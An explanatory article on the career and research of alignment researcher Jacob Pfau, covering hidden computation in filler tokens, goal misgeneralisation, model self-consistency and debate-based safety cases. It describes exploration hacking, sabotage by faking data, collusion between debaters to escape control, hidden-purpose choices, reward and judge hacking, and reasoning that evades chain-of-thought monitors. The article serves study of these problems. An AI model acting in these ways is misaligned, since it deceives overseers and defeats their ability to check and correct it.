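# Jacob Pfau: research career from New York University to the UK AI Security Institute and Resolution

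## Career and collaborators

Jacob Pfau is an AI alignment researcher at Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that he and six others founded in June 2026. Before that he was a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. At Resolution, Pfau works on scalable oversight, the branch of alignment research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check directly. For instance, someone who cannot follow a long proof may still have to decide whether to reward the system that wrote it.

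Pfau came to the subject by a roundabout route, and nearly everything he has published is joint work.

### Mathematics, medical images and philosophy

Most of the dates before 2024 come from the May 2024 version of the CV Pfau posted on his website. He studied mathematics at Amherst College in Massachusetts from September 2013 to May 2017 and also took a certificate in logic. He was a visiting student at ETH Zurich from January to August 2016. In September 2018 he began a master's year in computer science, on the data science track, at École Polytechnique near Paris.

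His first research post, at the Keiser Lab at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), overlapped with that year and ran from March 2019 to August 2020. He spent the last twelve months on a fellowship for linking images of skin cancer to genomic data. He worked on interpretability, which means finding out what a trained network responds to when it gives an answer. A network that sorts photographs of skin lesions can score well by detecting some artefact of the photographs instead of the disease. Models that score well on tests despite having learned the wrong thing are also a central concern in alignment. Pfau's first paper from the lab, in 2019, proposed a way to look for such artefacts across a whole dataset. A 2020 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, with Young as first author, stress-tested diagnostic models and found gaps in their readiness for clinical use. Young, Wei and Keiser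 were his regular co-authors in this period.

Pfau's CV lists no post for the year after August 2020. He probably turned to reinforcement learning then, a way of training a system so that actions that earn a higher numerical reward become more likely. According to the NYU Center for Data Science's biography page, *Jacob Pfau*, he worked on "mis-generalization in reinforcement learning" between his years at university. This work led to a 2022 conference paper with Koch, Langosco, Le and Sharkey on agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal.

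From September 2021 to August 2022 he took an MSc in Mind, Language and Embodied Cognition in the philosophy department at the University of Edinburgh. His dissertation was "When Decision Theories and AI Bluff in Games with Perfect Information". Decision theories are rival accounts of what a rational agent should choose. In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player can see all the earlier moves, so there is no hidden information to bluff about.

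### New York University

Pfau began a PhD at New York University (NYU) in the autumn of 2022 and came to study language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict it, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. He belonged to the NYU Alignment Research Group, which does empirical work with language models to address longer-term concerns about deploying highly capable AI. The group works closely with several others at the university, including the Center for Data Science, where Pfau was enrolled.

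Sam Bowman started the group. According to his website, he led it from 2022 to 2024, is on long-term leave from NYU, and works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The group continued after he left, and in July 2026 NYU still listed him as a leader, along with He He and Mengye Ren (NYU, 2026).

Sources differ on who supervised Pfau. His CV places him in the "Bowman Lab". The NYU Center for Data Science names both Bowman and He He as supervisors in the text of his biography, but lists only He He under "Faculty Advisor(s)". He He was probably the formal adviser, while Bowman continued to supervise him during his leave from NYU. Bowman said on an older NYU page that he was still advising research there but taking no new students.

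In 2022 Pfau was trying to show by experiment where language models fail to generalise honestly. He was also thinking about how to formalise the incentives towards deception that training might create. By May 2024 he described his current work as attacking and hardening language models, and studying what models gain from meaningless filler tokens and from written reasoning. His co-authors changed more from paper to paper in these years than they had at UCSF. He wrote a 2023 paper on running language models in reverse with Infanger, Sheshadri, Panda, Huebner and Michael, and joined many others in writing a survey, led by Casper, of the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

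Pfau also held two side posts during this period. From March to July 2023, he mentored four researchers at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people moving into the field, on a benchmark of whether language models are self-consistent on an arithmetic task. A paper on self-consistency under ambiguity, which Bartsch first-authored and Pfau co-authored, came out the same year and appears to have come from this project. In December 2023, he began a contract with Anthropic for a joint report on AI moral patienthood, the question of whether an AI system's interests could matter morally for its own sake. The contract was still running in May 2024, and its end date is not public.

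It is also unclear whether he has finished his PhD. In December 2025, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still described him as a research scientist at AISI and a PhD student at NYU. No public source since then records that he finished the degree or withdrew.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems, and develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. Its mission, according to the job advertisement *Research Manager* (2025), is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025.

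Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, led the alignment team's research. He had earlier run the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*, and he took up his post at AISI in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving, he describes starting a safety case team soon after he arrived and later splitting it into several teams. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The alignment team seems to have come out of that split, since it still used safety cases and was new in the spring of 2025.

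No source gives the exact date Pfau joined AISI. His CV of May 2024 lists no post there. On 23 April 2025, in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, he introduced himself as a member of the alignment team and called the team new. He had probably joined by 21 March 2025, when he posted *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a case study of automating interpretability research, because in May 2025 the team listed a post on automating interpretability among its own work.

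That count appears in the research agenda that AISI's alignment team published on 7 May 2025, which Pfau co-wrote. The team planned to write a safety case sketch for a promising approach to alignment, leaving holes wherever an argument or a piece of evidence was missing. It hoped that many of the holes would turn out to be well-defined problems in existing fields such as complexity theory or game theory. The team would then pay people in those fields, most of whom had never worked on alignment, to solve the problems in parallel.

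The first sketch concerned debate, a training method in which AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides who wins. Pfau wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) with Marie Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, his closest collaborators at AISI. In the April talk, he said that most of the same subproblems would remain if another oversight method replaced debate in the argument. A reader who did not expect debate to work agreed, commenting under the agenda that its subproblems would be broadly useful anyway.

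The team focused first on honesty, reasoning that many of the ways a misaligned system could cause large-scale harm involve deception, and that people could ask an honest system whether a plan would do harm. It also sought "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. In his talk, Pfau presented these guarantees as a middle way between testing current models, which cannot cover every case in advance, and fully proving that a given model only ever behaves safely, which looks out of reach.

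The team identified two weaknesses in this kind of guarantee. First, the proof describes the result of training only if training converges, and a model might prevent convergence by never trying the behaviour that training would have reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Second, results in learning theory typically guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance for error, and assume that failures occur at random. A sufficiently capable system might instead save its few permitted errors for when they would do the most damage. The team wrote in its agenda that safety cases built on such guarantees were still far off.

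The funding half of the plan became the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Pfau's list of forum posts includes the announcement and four of the guides to research areas published with it on 1 August. AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. By then, new backers had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (Resolution's founders later rounded the total up to £30 million). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could consult AISI's alignment researchers.

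The awards closely followed the agenda. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and proposed applying those tools to controlling AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution and so should be easier to predict. It is too early to say whether funding outside experts in this way will produce alignment results. The programme has stalled. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August AISI's page *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

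### Resolution

By then much of the team's leadership had left. On 10 June 2026 Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had run strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, launched a nonprofit called Sequent. Their partners came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how the shape of a network's space of possible settings governs what the network learns. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on it. The other founders were Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi.

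The nonprofit was renamed Resolution after two weeks, when it emerged that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification startup called Sequent about a month earlier. The new name refers to both a method of generating proofs in logic and a technique for smoothing out singularities in geometry.

The exact dates when Pfau joined and left AISI are hard to establish. His forum profile still read "UK AISI Alignment Team" in June 2026, but by September he had changed it to "Scalable oversight at Resolution".

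In the launch post, Resolution complained that alignment work at the AI companies is mostly reactive, producing methods that work but giving little insight into when they will fail. The founders wanted principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to situations nobody can easily control. They did not claim to have such reasons yet, and they conceded that no single approach was highly likely to succeed. They therefore planned to pursue several approaches, combining theory and experiment in one organisation, with AI agents doing a growing part of the research. The two founding groups were their model for how these approaches might help each other. Timaeus's mathematics might identify the "knobs", meaning the moments in training when an intervention has most effect, while scalable oversight research would have to work out where to set them.

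The organisation is a loose federation in which a handful of research directors decide on direction, culture and hiring in their own areas, and all report to Irving. Jeremy Gillen's announcement of a team for agent foundations, the attempt to build a basic theory of minds and goals, showed how loose it is. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he wrote that slowing or stopping the race to superintelligence generally mattered more than technical safety research. He had also worried that Resolution's interest in automation might speed up AI capabilities. His best guess was that it would not, but he made clear that joining did not mean he endorsed everything else done there.

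The founders could have joined an AI company instead, which they granted would have solved real problems, above all access to the newest models. They decided against it for two reasons. First, if the research turned up only obstacles, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". Second, they thought safety research inside the companies had collapsed into too few bets, and that urgent short-term work pulled in even people who arrived with other plans. Irving's view carries some weight because he had changed his mind. When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI developer, but in *Reflections on AISI* he called that "a bad take". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supported the first reason in *Import AI 461*, where he welcomed the launch partly because independence would let such a group raise the alarm about the leading companies,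 including his own.

The launch post set a first target of $100–150 million and a staff of 40 to 80 within two years. Within months, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, six weeks after their first conversation. Of this, $108 million is firm, which is enough to meet the original funding target and includes a small budget for grants to others. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the research needs. Resolution started with a single funder, but the founders hope to add others later. They expect the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market flotation to bring a great deal of new money into AI safety. If Resolution receives some of that money, it will find it a little harder to stay independent of the AI companies.

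Pfau's research has stayed fairly similar since he changed employers. His list of posts from autumn 2026 includes a study of the obstacles to automating alignment research faithfully, which treats the problem as one of scalable oversight. He has also been a mentor on a set of debate experiments by Arcadia Alignment, an outside research group.

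## Experiments on how models reason and generalise

Pfau's research before he joined AISI consisted mostly of experiments on models. Several of them address the problem that a system's behaviour can look right even when its internal workings are quite different from what that behaviour suggests. This problem affects anyone who supervises a language model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a model could get the benefit of such reasoning while writing only dots.

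### Filler tokens in a small model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a limited amount of computation for each one. Models usually do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. The written steps may help by breaking the problem into easier parts, as they would for a person, or the extra tokens may help simply by allowing more computation before the answer, whatever the tokens are. Researchers can test this with filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots, that replace the written reasoning. Dots contain no reasoning steps, so if they improve a model's answers, the extra computation must be responsible.

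Kshitij Sachan's early tests of filler on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), found no benefit. It was unclear whether the architecture could not use filler at all or these models had just never learned to, so Pfau and colleagues designed puzzles on which filler ought to help and trained a small model on them from scratch.

Their main puzzle is called 3SUM. The model receives a list of numbers and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position. Each position is added separately, without carrying, and only the last digit of each total counts, so 10 counts as 0. Take the list 01, 10, 73, 27. There are four ways to choose three numbers:

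- 01, 10 and 73 have first digits that add up to 8, so they fail.
- 01, 10 and 27 have first digits that add up to 3, so they fail.
- 01, 73 and 27 have first digits that add up to 9, so they fail.
- 10, 73 and 27 have first digits that add up to 10 and second digits that add up to 10, so they succeed.

The answer is "true".

On a long list, it is quicker to add the numbers in pairs and then look for a third number that brings a pair's sum to zero than to check every triple. Here the pair sums are 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The last is the sum of 73 and 27, and adding 10, which is also in the list, brings it to zero. None of the six sums depends on another, so a model can compute them all at once. At each dot, one layer of the network can add one pair and the next layer can look for the missing third number. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether there was a match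 at any dot.

The model had 34 million parameters and four layers, which is tiny by commercial standards. Pfau and colleagues trained it on 10 million examples and tested it on 2,000. They gave the version without dots five times as many passes through the data, to rule out too little training as the cause of its failures. Both versions learned the task on lists of six numbers. On lists of twelve, the version with dots scored 100% and the version without them scored 66%, which is close to guessing.

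In an easier puzzle, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero, but the researchers had shifted all the digits and revealed the shift only at the end of the input. The model's best accuracy across five runs was 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

The researchers also tested whether the model used the dots to compute its answer. They froze all of a trained 3SUM model except its last attention layer (attention is the operation that lets one token position draw on others) and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On a version of the puzzle easy enough to solve without filler, the same procedure needed only 2% of the dots. On the hard problems, the retrained layer was therefore using information from the dots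 rather than finding the answer by itself.

These results depended on unusual training data. Half the examples contained dots, and the other half spelled out the pair sums in a fixed order. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. They also tried a chain of thought closer to how a person might work, which checks the first digits of a triple and moves on to the second digits only if the first add up to zero, so each step depends on the result of the one before. In eight of nine runs, models trained on this kind of reasoning failed to use the dots, and the ninth model scored well while barely needing them. Most reasoning in ordinary text probably looks more like this than like a fixed table of pair sums, so it was doubtful whether a commercial model would learn to use the dots.

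### Why dots cannot replace every kind of reasoning

A model of this type passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Adding dots gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. Written reasoning also lets the model write down an intermediate result and feed it back into the first layer, so the next round of computation can build on it. Dots can't carry results back this way because they are the same whatever the model has just computed.

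This is why dots suit 3SUM, where the pair sums are independent, but not a problem such as following a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps. Computer scientists believe that a fixed number of layers can't solve that problem once the series is long enough, however many positions the model processes in parallel.

The formal version uses a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve if their size grows no faster than a power of the input length. If the number of dots grows within the same limit, a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can still solve only problems in TC⁰. A long enough chain of thought can let it solve problems outside TC⁰. Within TC⁰, dots probably still help with problems that nest several conditions, such as "there is an x, and a y, and a z, such that ...". With n inputs and k nested conditions, about nᵏ dots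 are enough to give every combination its own position. The claim that transformers without dots cannot solve such problems is a conjecture. The 3SUM results support it, but a trained model's failure does not prove that all such models must fail.

The experiments prove that hidden computation of this kind is possible, so a supervisor cannot conclude from empty text that no reasoning took place. They could not show that commercial models did the same, because the researchers had built the model for one puzzle, fed it numbers in a special format and supplied worked examples of the steps it would later carry out without writing them down. Pfau and his colleagues likewise thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from empty text, but expected the ability to emerge if natural language contained enough parallel problems and enough examples of how to solve them in parallel.

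### Filler tokens in large models

Later models did gain the ability to use filler tokens, apparently without being trained for it. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer maths problems immediately, with no written reasoning. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. The earliest model to show a measurable gain from filler or repetition was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, so the effect had gone unnoticed for well over a year.

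Pfau and colleagues seem to have been wrong about where filler would help. They expected whole-number addition to have too little structure for large models to benefit from it. But filler raised Opus 4.5's score on generated arithmetic problems from 46.8% to 58.7%, a bigger gain than on the competition problems, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. The effect also varies a good deal between models. GPT-4.1 gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

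In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler improved the accuracy of two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Gains were much smaller on questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to, where DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 21% to 24%.

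Because the weights were public, the researchers could also examine what the models computed at the filler dots. At each layer and dot, they translated the model's internal values into the words or numbers those values most resembled. They subtracted whatever appeared for every question, pooled the rest and gave the top 50 candidates to another language model, which guessed the hidden intermediate results without seeing the question. Its top two guesses contained the right values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the task and model. When the original model got a sum of two facts wrong, both facts were usually visible at the dots but their total was not, which means the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

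To test whether the answer depended on the internal values at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question into another. On a task that adds a given number to a single fact, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. More often, the copied values only made that answer more likely, moving it from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking. This is good evidence that the model does at least part of the computation at the dots.

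The 2024 paper had warned of "unauditable, hidden computations". *Reading Between the Dots* gives some reason to think that computation missing from the text may still be detectable in a model's internal values. But the tasks all had intermediate results that a single word or number could name, and the models were not hiding anything on purpose. A plan to deceive someone would be much harder to spot with this method. The method also requires access to those internal values, which outsiders do not have for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

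Filler may now be a smaller worry than how much the strongest models can do without writing out any reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, concluded from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the weakening came faster than they had anticipated. Marie Buhl, who wrote the debate safety case sketch with Pfau, is a co-author of the report.

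These tests measure more than the use of dots, and what they measure seems to have broader causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a chain of thought to base models that predict text more accurately and to some architecture changes. If that is right, the problem will grow as ordinary training improves, whether or not anyone teaches a model to use filler.

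### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

Before his PhD, Pfau studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays skilful but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. Pfau and Langosco modified the games, and Pfau helped to set up and train the agent in the main experiment. His CV lists the paper under an earlier title, "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning".

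In that experiment, the agent had to run through a level of the game CoinRun, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. It was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

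The other games produced similar failures:

- An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went out of its way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half of them were useless.

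In CoinRun, the two parts of a single agent had learned different things. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the actor learns from these estimates which moves to make. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it. A better critic might therefore not be enough to fix the actor's goal.

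Langosco and colleagues also formally defined goal misgeneralisation. Their definition compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with its probability if the agent is following a fixed set of responses with no aim. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the goal-directed explanation is more probable on average. In a small grid world, this test correctly distinguished an agent heading for the goal's old location from one that had got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the definition is of little use for testing a modern AI system.

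Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure, but the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the problem themselves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more general remedy, which is to train agents to minimise their worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent can do well overall while failing in the rare levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. Minimising the worst regret gives priority to those levels. The paper proves that approximately achieving this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation in its formal setting. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they did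 not always find the policy the theory requires.

### Self-consistency and self-knowledge

It is harder to tell what the language models Pfau studied at NYU aim at or believe. One possible check is to ask about the same thing in two ways and see whether the answers agree. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, with Pfau as last author, tested this on number sequences with more than one valid continuation in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023).

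For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 fits the rule 4x + 3, which gives 19 as the next number. It also fits a rule that multiplies x by 3 and combines the result with 3 in binary, which gives 15 again. The researchers asked a model for the next number and, in a separate conversation, for the rule. They counted the answers as consistent if the rule produced both the original sequence and the model's continuation. Consistency was 67% for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimated that independent choices would have given between 8.5% and 15%.

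The models' consistency looks real, but it probably exceeds chance by much less than the published margin. The estimates of chance consistency rest on accuracy on unambiguous sequences, where GPT-4 gave the exact rule only 59% of the time. On the ambiguous sequences, it gave a rule that fitted both the sequence and its own continuation 82% of the time, so it must have found valid rules more easily there. A model that always gave valid answers and chose at random between two continuations would agree with itself half the time.

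Telling the models to choose at random when several rules fitted made little difference to their consistency. However, a model could answer consistently without having settled on a single solution. Text-davinci-003, the only model whose output probabilities the researchers could see, almost always assigned higher probabilities to the other valid continuations than to any wrong one. The consistency scores all come from taking the model's most probable answer. With the random sampling that chatbots normally use, the alternatives would sometimes appear.

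The models also judged their own consistency poorly. When shown a rule and continuation they had produced and asked whether the two matched, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 answered yes too often and GPT-4 answered no too often. The experiment used old models and a narrow arithmetic task, so it is weak evidence about current systems. The result is still a reason not to rely on a model's report of its own consistency without checking it.

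Judging one's own answers is a small part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. In April 2023 Pfau posted a proposal for testing language models for situational awareness, subtitled "Violating Imitation". The subtitle suggests looking for behaviour that a model could not have learned just by imitating its training text. The proposal had a narrower aim than the story about early situational awareness that he had published two months earlier.

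His other NYU papers were more about finding and changing models' behaviour than explaining it. The 2023 paper on reverse language models, which Pfau lists as a NeurIPS workshop spotlight, was about getting a model to produce particular behaviours. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), which he co-authored, was about changing a deployed model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities.

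## The debate safety case and experiments on debate training

At AISI, Pfau moved from studying how models behave to studying how to train models whose answers nobody can check directly. Most of his work on this problem concerns debate.

### How debate should reward honesty

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In the simplest version, a proposer answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides whether to accept it. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the critic has a reason to look for mistakes and the proposer has a reason to avoid them. After training, the developer can use the proposer without the debate.

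The method relies on mistakes being easier to point out than whole answers are to check. A judge who could never read a 300-page proof may still be able to check one line if the critic identifies it and explains why it fails. In the full version, the proposer splits its answer into smaller claims, the critic disputes one, and the two repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. They follow only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, as players do in a single game of Go. If both players are strong, the result of the game is evidence about which moves were good, although the players never tried the alternatives.

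In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could lead a limited judge to the right answer even on problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. A computer can quickly tell that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors may take far too long. A dishonest proposer could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of those claims is false, but the critic can't tell which, so it can't show the judge where the mistake is.

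Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem by having the critic assign each claim a probability, which the proposer then has to prove wrong. If the critic gives every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, and the proposer cannot find the factor either, the proposer cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong. The protocol works only for questions that meet a stability condition, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. For other questions it returns no answer, which is safe but not useful.

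### The safety case sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes debate the core of an argument that a particular system would be safe to use. Pfau and his co-authors imagine a language model, slightly better than people at research, that an AI company uses for its own AI research. One copy advises staff and cannot run code. The other works in an offline data centre on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Staff may not ask either copy questions that involve value judgements.

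The authors concentrate on the danger that the agent will sabotage research, for instance by faking data. To show that it could not do enough of this to cause an unacceptable outcome, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as they can.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company is using the system.
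4. So few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The developer would need two things to show that the debaters play well: a proof that good enough debaters can exist without impossible amounts of computation, and signs that further training has stopped helping. The developer would also need an "exploration guarantee" to rule out exploration hacking, which is evidence that neither debater is leaving a much better strategy untried. Nobody knows how to get one, but one idea is to freeze the proposer, train the critic further against it and see whether the proposer's reward falls. The paper describes its view that exploration hacking is the main danger here as "mostly a hunch" and leaves the space for evidence blank.

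It is harder to show that good play produces correct answers, because the company wants to use the system on questions that have no answer key. The authors therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and put each line of argument to a simulated human judge. The developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and good reasons to believe M. The authors list several ways in which M might fail:

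- A debater could use a word in different senses in different claims, and a judge who sees only the last claim would miss it.
- Some good research judgement may be impossible to put into explicit arguments.
- Human judges make systematic errors, which do not average out over training as random ones do.
- The model that simulates the human judge might itself be deceptive.

Trial debates on questions with known answers would show how reliable human judges are, at least in subjects such as mathematics. The authors expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also have no evidence yet that the relevant questions meet the stability condition.

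To keep the error rate from rising during use, the developers would continue training the system. They would submit every answer and action to debate and retrain the system at regular intervals. They would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in a run. Since nobody can say which errors would get past the judge, the safety case assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, that is about ten bad actions, so the claim holds only if sabotage takes well over ten. The count would be wrong if copies of the model in separate runs could work together despite the resets. They might do this without communicating, since copies of one model can predict each other's choices.

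The argument covers only "low-stakes" settings, where a few errors do little damage. The most dangerous superhuman systems probably will not be used in such settings. The authors conclude that even the low-stakes argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases borrow the name from safety engineering but neglect its practice of managing hazards throughout a system's life. That criticism seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, since half of its main claims are about what happens after deployment.

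### Collusion and hidden choices

A commenter on the forum version objected that the debaters might do better by cooperating to deceive the judge and escape human control, much as prisoners forced to compete might plan a breakout together. One author replied that a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out. If developers could verify that neither debater could gain much from other strategies, they would have some evidence against collusion. The author conceded that the sketch does little about collusion between a debater and the judge, but thought the judge might be too weak a model to collude.

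This reply makes the safety case depend even more on exploration guarantees. Brown-Cohen and Kenton make a more modest argument in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about debate experiments at Google DeepMind. They accept that misaligned models could easily collude, and propose starting debate training while models are still aligned enough not to.

A companion post from AISI, *Unexploitable search*, deals with harm that debate might miss because every answer is correct. When a task has many equally good answers, a misaligned system could always choose the ones that serve a hidden purpose, such as research advice that is sound but steers people away from an important experiment. The post proposes a game that rewards a system for varying its choices unpredictably. One commenter objected that this could push a well-behaved system into sometimes giving bad answers.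 The reply was that harmless kinds of variation far outnumber harmful ones, but that this would probably not be enough where a single bad answer could be disastrous.

### Training debaters against a weak judge

Two 2026 studies on Pfau's list of posts tested simple forms of debate. Lennie Wells and Joan Velja carried out one at MATS, mentored by Shi Feng and Pfau. Wells wrote the text, and Pfau and Velja reviewed it. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer solved competition mathematics problems, the critic attacked the solutions, and the judge's verdicts set the rewards. The researchers kept the true answers out of debate training and used them to measure proposal accuracy, or how often the proposer was right.

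They also trained a proposer without a critic, expecting the worst results when the judge's verdict still set the reward and the best when the true answer did. Proposal accuracy rose in every run, and debate ranked between these two methods. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because it could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly.

The Llama judge, however, became less reliable as training went on. In the longer debates, it rejected more and more correct solutions after the first 50 steps, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. The critic would even agree with the proposer at first, then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is judge hacking, or winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right.

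The proposer probably kept improving because training compared its eight attempts at each problem with one another. If the judge accepts one in five correct solutions and only one in twenty wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more than the average attempt. The results are preliminary because the published curves come from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

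Google DeepMind has stronger evidence. In the paper that shares the blog post's title, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own, and its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but it matters more that accuracy did not fall after its peak, because a developer with no answer key cannot tell when that peak occurs.

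The DeepMind critic hacked the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, provided the proposer's first answer is right. The safety case, however, requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. It also relies on debate after deployment, where a critic that could persuade the judge to reject anything would get sound papers rejected along with sabotaged ones.

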